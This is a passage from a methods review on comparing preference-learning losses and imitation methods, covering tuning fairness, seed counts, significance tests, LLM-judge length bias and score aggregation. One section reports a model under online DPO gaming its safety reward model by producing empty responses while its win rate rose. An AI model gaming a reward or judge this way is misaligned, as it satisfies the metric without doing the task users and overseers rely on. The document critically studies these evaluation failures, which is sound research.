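| Base model | Preference part plus SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT model | Preference part plus SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT model | Preference part only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4 from the same SFT model. A paper that compared ORPO in its original form with DPO would report a large win for DPO, 23.4 to 14.8, even though the two score about the same when both start from an SFT model. The improvement required both adding a separate SFT stage and removing the SFT term from the loss; the middle row has only the first change. The SFT term is partly redundant because $\log\sigma(o_c)$ equals $\ell_c$, so ASFT's preference part already contains it.

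Next they multiplied the log-odds by a scale $\beta$, as DPO does with its log-ratios. The original losses correspond to $\beta = 1$. On TL;DR summaries, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to about 87%, and ORPO's by 7.0 points. The best value for ASFT was 0.001. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, ASFT gained 8.3 points and ORPO gained 3.5.

After making these changes, they tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for each method. In this table, "LC" is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, and ArenaHard is a second benchmark that uses a language model as judge. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are the three additional pointwise methods.

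| Method | Type | 3B, LC | 8B, LC | 8B, LC, mean of best three settings | 8B, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
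| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

The ranking of the pairwise methods depends on how many settings are averaged. ORPO's length-controlled score is 1.4 points higher than DPO's when each method uses its best setting, but 0.5 points lower when each score is the average of the method's three best settings. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points, so neither gap is strong evidence that one method is better. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, so the results do little to distinguish those seven.

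### Do pairwise losses really win?

On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which counts how many of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Only the actual split did, so $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$.

A p-value of 0.014 is the smallest this test can produce, however large the gap. For ArenaHard, the test gave 0.014 both at 3B, where the groups differed by 1.4 points, and at 8B, where they differed by 4.9. All four metrics reached 0.014 at 8B, but all four were computed from the same eight trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

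A different experiment better isolates the effect of the pairwise form. The team took the scores from two other methods, AlphaPO and a version of DPO with a different divergence, and used each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, where a program checks the answers. The pairwise version scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 and 0.9 at 14 billion.

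Tuning may explain part of the gap between pointwise and pairwise methods on Llama 8B. Three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so an even lower rate might have helped them. On Mistral 7B, though, all four pairwise methods also did best at the lowest rate, and they still beat all the pointwise ones. The two groups also overlap slightly, since Cal-DPO's loss contains a pairwise term as well as two pointwise ones.

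The proposed explanation is that a pointwise method uses some of the model's capacity to remove differences between prompts, because the answers to some prompts all tend to score high and the answers to others all tend to score low. A pairwise method doesn't need to do this, since adding a constant to both scores in a pair leaves its loss unchanged, whereas it usually changes a pointwise loss. The difference shouldn't matter if the task is easy enough for the model to both remove these differences and rank the answers to each prompt, or so hard that it can do neither.

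The team tested this with tiny networks and artificial prompt biases, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. Without bias, all the losses were equally accurate. With bias, pairwise losses were more accurate at three hidden units, but the difference disappeared above four. This resembles the language model results, where the difference was clear at 8B but not on the easy summarization task or with the 3B model. However, deciding which language model corresponds to three hidden units is largely guesswork.

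### Twenty variants at one setting

The other large comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used a framework called OXRL to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, including DPO, five times each. It tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO came first with 53.9% and SimPO last with 38.2%.

After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The paper concludes that changing the loss changes performance by about one percentage point and that people can safely use plain DPO.

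How large would an improvement have had to be for this test to find it? The correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.26%. With five runs per method, the difference must then be about 4.3 times its standard error. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If the other variant varies as much, the smallest significant gap is

$$4.3 \times 2.27 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

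ORPO's lead of 4.1 points falls short of that threshold. A variant with a true advantage of 6.2 points would pass the test only about half the time, and 80% power requires a true advantage of about 7.5 points. The paper states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point effect, but with this much variation the chance of detecting one is around 1%. The study therefore rules out very large improvements over DPO, but it provides little evidence about the gains of two or three points that papers on new variants typically report.

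The same data suggest that the losses do differ. The averages for the 18 losses other than SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst performers, range from 45.8% to 53.9%. Chance alone would give a range of about 4 points. A test of whether all 18 share the same mean gives an F statistic of about 5, where a value near 1 would be expected if they did. "About one point" is therefore not a good summary, although we can't tell from these data which of the losses beat DPO.

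ORPO's first place may come more from SFT than from the odds-ratio term. The OXRL version kept the SFT term in the loss, and SFT alone scored 54.4% in the study's main comparison, slightly higher than ORPO and well above DPO.

### SimPO at a two-hundredth of its best scale

OXRL used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method in its main comparison and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for every preference method. It also set SimPO's margin to 0.5. OXRL calls the variants' settings published defaults, but the SimPO settings are far from what other researchers use.

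DPO's $\beta$ multiplies a sum over tokens, whereas SimPO's multiplies an average. For 200-token answers, a DPO scale of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a SimPO scale of about $0.1 \times 200 = 20$. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that these same values worked best when they tuned DPO and SimPO for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. OXRL, which also trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics, used 0.1 for both methods. That was the best value for DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuning, but 200 times smaller than the best value for SimPO.

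The margin makes this worse. Gorbatovski et al. cite SimPO's recommended $\gamma/\beta$ of about 0.5, but OXRL used 5. A ratio of 0.5 requires the average token of the chosen response to be about 1.6 times as likely as that of the rejected one, while a ratio of 5 requires it to be about 148 times as likely, which hardly any pair of sensible responses could achieve.

Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma\big(\gamma - \beta(\ell_c - \ell_r)\big)$. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, this factor drops from 0.73 to 0.27 as the gap between the two averages grows from 0 to 1, so pairs have less influence once the model ranks them correctly. With OXRL's values, the factor only drops from 0.62 to 0.60 over the same range, so these pairs keep almost all of their influence. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the resulting updates move the model.

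SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against SimPO. But the mismatch can't fully explain the result, because SimPO came first at 7 billion with the same settings.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

The reversal at 7B is the study's best-known result, and it depends on how the grader reads an answer. Strict matching accepts a number only in the prescribed format. Flexible matching also finds it elsewhere in the text. The paper gives both scores, in percent:

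| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

KTO is a variant that learns from single responses labeled good or bad. At 3B, SFT raises the strict score by 7 points and lowers the flexible one by 19. By the strict measure, the 3B model also scores lower than the 0.5B model, which scored 19.6% before training. The 3B ranking therefore reflects formatting more than mathematical ability.

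At 7B, SimPO ranks first under strict matching but fourth of five under flexible matching, where DPO ranks first. The paper attributes SimPO's higher strict score to exceptionally good formatting. More likely, the model often kept writing after giving its answer. Flexible matching in the standard grading software takes the last number in the response, so any later number would replace a correct one. Either way, the claim that SimPO goes from worst to best with scale holds under only one of the two graders.

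The author also found a bug that made the reported standard deviation zero. PyTorch, the library behind the training code, shuffles data with its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the program passes another value. OXRL didn't pass one, so runs with different seeds saw the data in the same order and produced identical models. After the fix, SimPO's average at 1.5B dropped from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

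The author did not repeat the 7B runs, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size effectively compares a single run of each. The bug also does not explain why every variant's accuracy varied between seeds in the 20-variant experiment, even though twelve variants ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in that experiment and 0.61 in the three repaired runs. If 0.61 is closer to the true value, repeating the experiment properly could detect much smaller gaps between variants.

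### What separate tuning changes

Using the same $\beta$ for every method can make a comparison unfair, because these losses multiply different quantities by $\beta$. On Llama 8B, the best values in Gorbatovski's study ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1.0 for SimPO, a factor of more than 3,000. The best value also differed between tasks. DPO's rose from 0.003 on Llama 8B with general instructions to 0.1 on Qwen 7B with mathematics, while ORPO's fell from 0.5 to 0.001.

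Other teams also search different ranges. These are the values they tried or recommend for SimPO:

| Source | Scale $\beta$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) | 1.0 to 1.5 | About 1.2 |
| *Dr. SoW* (2024) | 10 and 18 | 0.3 times $\beta$ |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) | 2.5 to 10 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

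Every value of $\beta$ in the table is at least three times OXRL's. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* recommends SimPO partly because its results vary little with its settings, but *Dr. SoW* retunes it for every dataset because training is unstable. Both could be right over the ranges of settings they tried.

Tuning each method separately can also make a comparison unfair. At each learning rate, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tries three configurations of DPO (three values of $\beta$) and 15 of SimPO (three values of $\beta$ combined with five margins), which gives SimPO more chances to find a good one. Gorbatovski's comparison put SimPO at a disadvantage in one respect, because on Llama 8B it tried one learning rate for SimPO and three or four for the other methods.

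The metric used to choose hyperparameters also matters. The *SimPO* paper (2024) reports that as the method's margin increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) ran a dense grid search for DPO at several model sizes and found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores. A team that chooses DPO's settings by validation loss and its own method's by win rate would handicap DPO without changing DPO's search budget.

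### What the judge rewards

Most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and such judges tend to rate longer responses higher. A loss that makes responses longer can therefore raise the win rate without making them better. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 models how the judge's choices depend on length and estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

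Adjusting for response length can change which method wins. In Gorbatovski's first experiment, ORPO led DPO on the length-controlled score, 24.1 to 23.4, but DPO led on the raw win rate, 20.0 to 17.8. The adjustment raised ORPO's score by 6.3 points and DPO's by 3.4, which suggests that ORPO's answers were shorter. Both leads are within the noise, but researchers could present either as a main result.

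The ranking reversed more clearly on Mistral 7B, where IPO beat SimPO on the length-controlled score (24.5 to 23.1) but lost on ArenaHard (15.9 to 22.3). The ArenaHard gap is well outside the confidence intervals. Length may contribute to it, but the two benchmarks also use different prompts.

Controlling for length does not help when a judge rewards something worse than padding. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with online DPO, using the same reward model to label new responses and to measure the win rate over the SFT model. In one run on harmlessness prompts, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. The reward model in that run was trained to judge safety, and an empty response contains nothing harmful.

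Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which exposes such failures. With a weak reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 98% but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. With a stronger judge, its win rate was only 61%, but its accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Comparing only win rates would therefore make the less accurate model look far better.

The choice of judge also affected the team's main comparison, between picking training pairs at random and picking those expected to be most informative. On Qwen3-1.7B, random selection scored 85% and informative selection 66% with GPT-5-mini as judge, but both scored about 61% with the stronger reward model. Since each judge also labeled the training data, the experiment doesn't separate the judge's effect on training from its effect on scoring.

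### Does the data matter more than the loss?

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and all training settings fixed and changed the preference data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before DPO, and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on which of five public datasets was used. A mixture they selected from all five raised the average to 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than the best single dataset. In most of the datasets, an independent reward model scored the "rejected" response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs.

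The mixture leads partly because the team tuned it. The first version beat the best single dataset by only 0.2 points. The team then identified the benchmarks it did badly on, added math, coding and instruction-following examples, and tested it on the same benchmarks again. This tuning doesn't affect the differences among the five original datasets.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the best and worst of the five datasets differed by 2.5 points on Djuhera and colleagues' benchmarks, while the best and worst of Gorbatovski's four tuned pairwise losses differed by 1.3 points on mathematics. This comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks differ. A direct test would train several losses on several datasets and tune each combination.

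The choice of pairs can even determine whether DPO helps. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to write paper abstracts in the style of particular users. The SFT model scored 0.367 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what the user really wrote. DPO lowered the score to 0.249 when each pair set the user's text against a random response from the base model. With the team's own method of choosing pairs, the same loss raised the score to 0.448. That method chooses pairs by their ROUGE scores on the training texts, so it optimizes the test metric directly, while the random baseline does not. The drop below the SFT score is therefore more informative than the gain, because it shows how much harm badly chosen pairs can do.

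Rankings of losses also change from one set of preference pairs to another. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024, *PORT*) built pairs from GSM8K's worked solutions, for example by replacing the digits in a correct step with random ones, and found that DPO did better than KTO and ORPO. OXRL also used GSM8K's training problems but made pairs from the model's own answers, and both ORPO and KTO scored above DPO. The models and settings differed too, so the pairs may not be the only cause.

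### The best case for the variants

SimPO's strongest advantage is that it needs no reference model, so it uses less memory and computation, and after tuning it scores about as well as DPO on general instructions. *Dr. SoW* chose it for this reason. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* tuned three methods and judged SimPO the best starting point, with a length-normalized version of DPO usually second. This suggests that length normalization is what helps, because this version of DPO keeps the reference model. On Gorbatovski's mathematics benchmarks, however, DPO beat SimPO by 1.3 points at both model sizes, even though SimPO's search covered more settings.

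Some newer variants reportedly outperform tuned competitors. *ξ-DPO* (2026) is designed to make SimPO's settings easier to choose. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat the best SimPO results from several rounds of careful tuning. It also beat AlphaDPO, another recent variant, by a relative 12% on one Mistral model, but did slightly worse on one Llama model. These results are better evidence than a win over an untuned baseline, but they come mostly from a single judged benchmark.

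*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes MaPPO, a modification that adds prior knowledge about rewards to the loss. It improved DPO, SimPO, IPO and two other methods on most of the benchmarks tested, with no extra setting to tune. Comparing each loss with and without the same addition is a sound design, and agreement across five losses makes it less likely that the gains came from a lucky configuration. But the modified losses use reward information that the originals lack. Testing a version of DPO that used the same information to filter its training pairs would show whether the gain depends on changing the loss.

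## What practice would make a comparison trustworthy?

The two large comparisons of preference losses each ran every method in one pipeline and still disagreed about SimPO, so sharing code is not enough. A fair comparison also depends on what the paper claims, which details could have produced the same result, and how much tuning each method got. Six steps would prevent most of the errors described so far:

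1. State the claim before running anything. A method may learn a better reward, train a better policy or need less data. A claim about the reward calls for training new policies on a frozen copy of it, and a claim about data calls for scores at several dataset sizes. Without this step, a high return can pass for evidence of a good reward.
2. Include a constant reward and a tuned version of behavioral cloning among the baselines. For language models, a coin-flip reward does the same job as the constant. These baselines measure how much of the score is available to a method that has learned nothing about the task, or that only copies.
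3. Give all episodes the same length, or have every method learn a value for the time after the end. Otherwise the sign of the reward may decide the result.
4. Run the same reinforcement learning algorithm under every method, so that a faster algorithm doesn't look like a better reward.
5. Run every method with and without each detail that might explain the gap. This catches leads that belong to the detail.
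6. Publish every setting, along with the ranges searched, the number of trials and the rule for picking the winner. Readers otherwise can't tell a better method from a better-tuned one.

The fourth step can favor one method, as GMMIL's collapse after the switch to off-policy training suggests. Repeating the comparison with a second algorithm shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of algorithm.

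Baselines also have to fit the claim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a method for safe behavior that produces fewer safety violations than ordinary PPO. This is expected because ordinary PPO isn't designed to avoid violations, so the comparison needs to include other safety methods.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give an example of a well-matched control for preference learning in *ResponseRank*. They claim that the time a person takes to choose carries information about the strength of the preference, and that a reward model can use this information to learn from fewer comparisons. They tested this on synthetic data, varying the number of comparisons and doing 100 runs per setting. Their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61% to 83% of it. They also trained their method on shuffled response times,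 which kept the new loss and batch construction but removed the information in the times. The gain disappeared, so it came from the response times. However, the times were simulated, and real ones may be less informative.

A claim about how much data a method needs should also count the data used for tuning. Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from 700 human choices between clips. If someone tunes such a method with 25 trials, and people make 700 new choices between clips from each trial's policy, the total is 17,500 choices.

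### A two-by-two example

Suppose a new preference-learning method solves 74% of a set of robot tasks and the old one solves 61%. The new program also applies weight decay to its reward model, which the old program doesn't. All the numbers here are invented. The paper contains two of the four possible combinations, and a skeptical reader runs the other two:

| Method | Without weight decay | With weight decay | Effect of weight decay |
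|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 61 | 74 | +13 |
| New | 62 | 74 | +12 |
| New minus old | +1 | 0 | |

The 13-point lead is gone. Averaged over the two columns, the new method adds half a point and weight decay adds 12.5.

How sure can the reader be? With ten runs in each cell and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, each method has 20 runs in total, and the standard error of the method's average effect is

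$$4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 1.3$$

The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 3 points, which rules out anything like the published lead but is consistent with a small improvement. Whether the method's effect depends on weight decay is harder to tell. The estimate is a difference between two differences, $0 - 1 = -1$, with a standard error of 2.5. Halving that error to about 1.3 would take four times as many runs.

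Five suspected details with two options each already make 32 combinations, or 64 cells for two methods. It takes fewer runs to start by giving the old method all of the new program's details at once and retuning it. If the new method's lead disappears, the claim fails, and working out which detail was responsible is optional. If some of the lead remains, the details can't fully explain it. Randomly sampling combinations, as Orsini and colleagues did, is better when the details themselves are the subject.

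### What counts as equal tuning?

"We tuned all methods equally" can mean several things:

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal settings | What happens if someone swaps the method and changes nothing else? | The settings may suit only one method |
| Equal search budgets | Which method should someone choose who can afford this many trials? | The answer depends on the search ranges and on how many settings each method has |
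| Best-known settings | Which method has produced the best result so far? | Some methods have had years of attention and others a week |

All three questions are legitimate, but a comparison becomes misleading when it is designed for one of them and its conclusion answers another. OXRL, for example, used one $\beta$ for every preference loss and concluded that SimPO was the worst of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats fairness as a comparable chance to perform well, which needn't involve identical settings. That is a good default for claims that one method is better than another in general.

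Using the same settings for every method can still make a strong test if those settings were tuned for a competing method. In one set of experiments, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) tuned the learning rate for a competing method and then used it for all methods. If that rate suits the new method poorly, the new method is at a disadvantage, so a win is convincing. A loss would have been hard to interpret, because the learning rate could have caused it.

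Budgets also need a common unit. One PPO trial can take many times as much computation as one DPO trial, so giving each method 30 trials can result in very unequal computing budgets.

The largest study of tuning in this area is by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten offline reinforcement learning and imitation algorithms on up to 114 datasets, with about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. They also ran several of the original programs with the published or closest available settings. On the 49 datasets in both sets of runs, tuning reversed the order of two well-known offline algorithms, IQL and BCQ. Behavioral cloning, often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, moved to about the middle on robot control. On Atari it came second, behind a version of cloning that copies only the highest-scoring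 recordings. (That version needs to know the true rewards, so it isn't available as a baseline when they are unknown.)

Omi and colleagues also compared the variation between settings with the variation between seeds. Settings mattered more in 92% of the algorithm–dataset pairs, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal. Running twenty seeds of one badly chosen configuration therefore measures the variation between seeds precisely but leaves out the variation between settings, which is usually larger.

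Searching over configurations creates its own bias, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose 25 configurations are equally good and seed noise has a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports for DPO. On average, the best of the 25 scores will be about 4.5 points too high, while the best of five will be about 2.6 points too high. A team that gives its own method 25 trials and the baseline five can therefore expect a lead of 1.8 points from noise alone. Rerunning each winner with new seeds and reporting only those runs removes this bias and takes little extra compute.

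### Reporting performance at every budget

Since the winner can change with the number of trials, the most informative report is a curve that shows how good a result to expect from each budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how to get the whole curve from a single random search. Sort the $N$ scores from the search as $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$. The expected best score after $n$ trials is

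$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best of $n$ random draws from the list. The formula requires no extra training runs because it reuses ones that most papers discard.

In an invented example with five trials of each method, method A scores 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and method B scores 20, 40, 55, 65 and 75.

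| Trials | A, expected best | B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 63.6 | 70.8 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B is better for anyone who can run more. A table of best scores would show only 75 against 64.

Dodge and colleagues found such crossings in real comparisons of text classifiers. Logistic regression beat a neural network at budgets below about ten trials and lost at larger ones. In another comparison, of three ways of representing words, one did best with under two hours of computing, another with between six hours and a day, and the third with ten days. So two honest teams with different budgets could have published opposite conclusions.

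The curve is an estimate and can be a poor one. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data, and the resulting curves led to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. They therefore put a confidence band around the curve. If $F(y)$ is the probability that one random trial scores at most $y$, the best of $k$ trials scores at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^k$, so a band around $F$ gives a band around the whole curve. Bootstrap bands, the usual alternative, contained the true curve less often than they should.

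Lourie and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule for reading two such bands. The evidence is weak if one band excludes the other method's estimated curve, fair if both bands exclude the other method's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the range.

Orsini and colleagues' rankings, which reflect a budget of about 13 trials, describe one point on such a curve.

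These formulas assume independent random trials. An automatic search that uses earlier results to choose later trials breaks that assumption, so the only way to get its curve is to repeat the whole search several times.

Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. On robot control, they found most of the improvement within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Their recommendation seems reasonable for finding a good policy, but less so for ranking two methods that perform similarly.

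### Tuning when nobody knows the true reward

Everything above assumes that each trial can be scored. In a benchmark, the score is the return under the true reward, but reward learning is meant for tasks where nobody can write that reward down. A team that tunes an imitation method on the true return is using information that the method's users won't have.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained behavioral cloning, an adversarial method similar to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and PWIL on the five MuJoCo robots and four Adroit hand tasks. Each pair of method and task got 100 configurations with five seeds each. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom tries 25 of the configurations and keeps the one that looks best by some measure. The measures that don't need the true reward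 were:

- action error, the squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions in the states the expert visited;
- state divergence, the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of states into the other;
- a novelty score from a network trained on the expert's data, which is high in unfamiliar states;
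- the return under the method's own learned reward.

When tuned on the true return, all three methods, including cloning, matched or beat the expert on almost every task. State divergence was the best substitute for the true return with all three methods. Using it to choose both the method and its settings gave returns close to the expert's on both groups of tasks. For each method by itself, though, tuning on any substitute gave much lower returns on the Adroit tasks than tuning on the true return. Published scores on tasks like these may therefore be well above what a user could get without the true return.

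The learned reward was a poor guide, usually worse than action error. For the adversarial method, this is probably because each run's discriminator keeps changing, so a return of 500 in one run and 600 in another are not on the same scale. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes dividing the policy's learned reward by the expert's under the same discriminator, in the hope that the discriminator's errors cancel. They cancel only if they scale both rewards by the same factor, and a discriminator that has memorized the demonstrations would inflate only the expert's reward.

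A substitute measure can also favor the method that optimizes it. When practitioners chose between methods by action error, they got results similar to cloning's even where cloning wasn't the best, probably because cloning minimizes that error. State divergence might give PWIL a similar advantage, since PWIL minimizes a related distance.

The other option is to tune on a task whose reward is known and use those settings on the new task. Hussenot and colleagues report the result for every pair of tasks. The table compares the score from settings tuned on the task itself, using its true return, with the average score from settings tuned on each of the eight other tasks. A score of 1 is the expert's level.

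| Task | Cloning, own | Cloning, others | Adversarial, own | Adversarial, others | PWIL, own | PWIL, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| Walker2d | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Door | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.39 |

On Ant and Humanoid, the adversarial method beats cloning when tuned on the task and loses clearly when tuned elsewhere. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning on one set of environments and comparing methods only on another. That rule would reverse some published rankings, and the reversed ranking is the relevant one for a user who can't tune on the real task. State divergence is the better option where it can be computed, since it beat transferring settings even from all the other tasks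 in the same group.

Hussenot and colleagues used demonstrations from trained policies, so state divergence still needs to be tested on human demonstrations. It could fail if the person moves at a different pace or stops early.

Practice has been slow to change. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) chose each algorithm's settings by the highest true reward at any of ten checkpoints, with each checkpoint measured over ten attempts. Omi and colleagues also rank their trials by true return, so their tuned imitation scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

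### How many seeds does a small gap need?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs of one method and $\delta$ the gap that the experiment should be able to detect. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a test at the 5% level to find the gap 80% of the time, $\delta$ has to be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, which gives

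$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2.27$ and $\delta = 2$ points, $n$ is 20.2, so each method needs about 21 seeds. Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds needed. The last column applies OXRL's correction for 19 comparisons.

| Gap to detect | Seeds per method, one comparison | Seeds per method, 19 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 81 | 153 |
| 2 points | 21 | 39 |
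| 4 points | 6 | 10 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from a few pilot runs, and the estimate can be far off. If five runs give a standard deviation of 2.27, a 95% interval for the true value goes from about 1.4 to 6.5, assuming normally distributed scores. Detecting a 2-point gap could then require anywhere from 8 to 167 seeds. A sensible plan is to start with a moderate number and fix a rule in advance for when to add more, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant would produce false positives.

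Running more seeds also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a finite test set, because every run answers the same problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points even for a single fixed model. Two methods tested on the same problems share part of this error, which makes the comparison between them more precise, but a 1-point gap may still reflect the choice of problems more than a difference in mathematical ability.

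The correction in the last column is necessary because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Without it, ORPO ($p = 0.013$) and another variant, DPOP ($p = 0.019$), would have counted as significant improvements on DPO in OXRL's data. The number of tests should include comparisons that the team ran but left out of the paper, and usually only the team knows how many there were.

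Registering the analysis beforehand helps make a comparison trustworthy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on learning from comparisons, first ran a sweep with three seeds, which suggested that its method was the least sensitive to its settings. A pre-registered test with ten seeds did not confirm this. At their worst settings, the new method kept 89% of its best performance on one control task and PPO kept 54%, but on another task the new method kept 74% and PPO kept 92%. The paper withdrew the claim.

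### Combining scores from many tasks

The plain average is a fragile summary of results across many tasks because one extreme score can shift it a lot. For example, a method might have these eight normalized scores, where 1 is the expert's level: 0.10, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.65 and 3.00. Their mean is 0.84, which is higher than all but one of them. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. In this example, it is 0.60. The median is about the same, but it depends only on the middle of the list, so it varies more from one set of runs to the next.

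Agarwal and colleagues pair the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval. The program draws runs at random with replacement, separately within each task, and recomputes the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Agarwal and colleagues prefer such intervals to significance tests because an interval shows which gaps remain plausible. They also traced some published gains on Atari to changes in evaluation protocol that no interval corrects for, such as reporting a maximum where other papers report the final score.

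The bootstrap has limits with few runs. Three runs of a task allow only ten different resamples, and none can include a result worse than the worst of the three. In *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, Burushkina and Thomas (2026) point out that the usual intervals may miss the true value more often than they should, and derive intervals with guaranteed coverage.

A larger worry is that the interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so a method that fails completely on a fifth of the tasks can score as well as one that never fails. Those failures may matter more than the average for a robot that works near people, so papers should also report the individual task scores.

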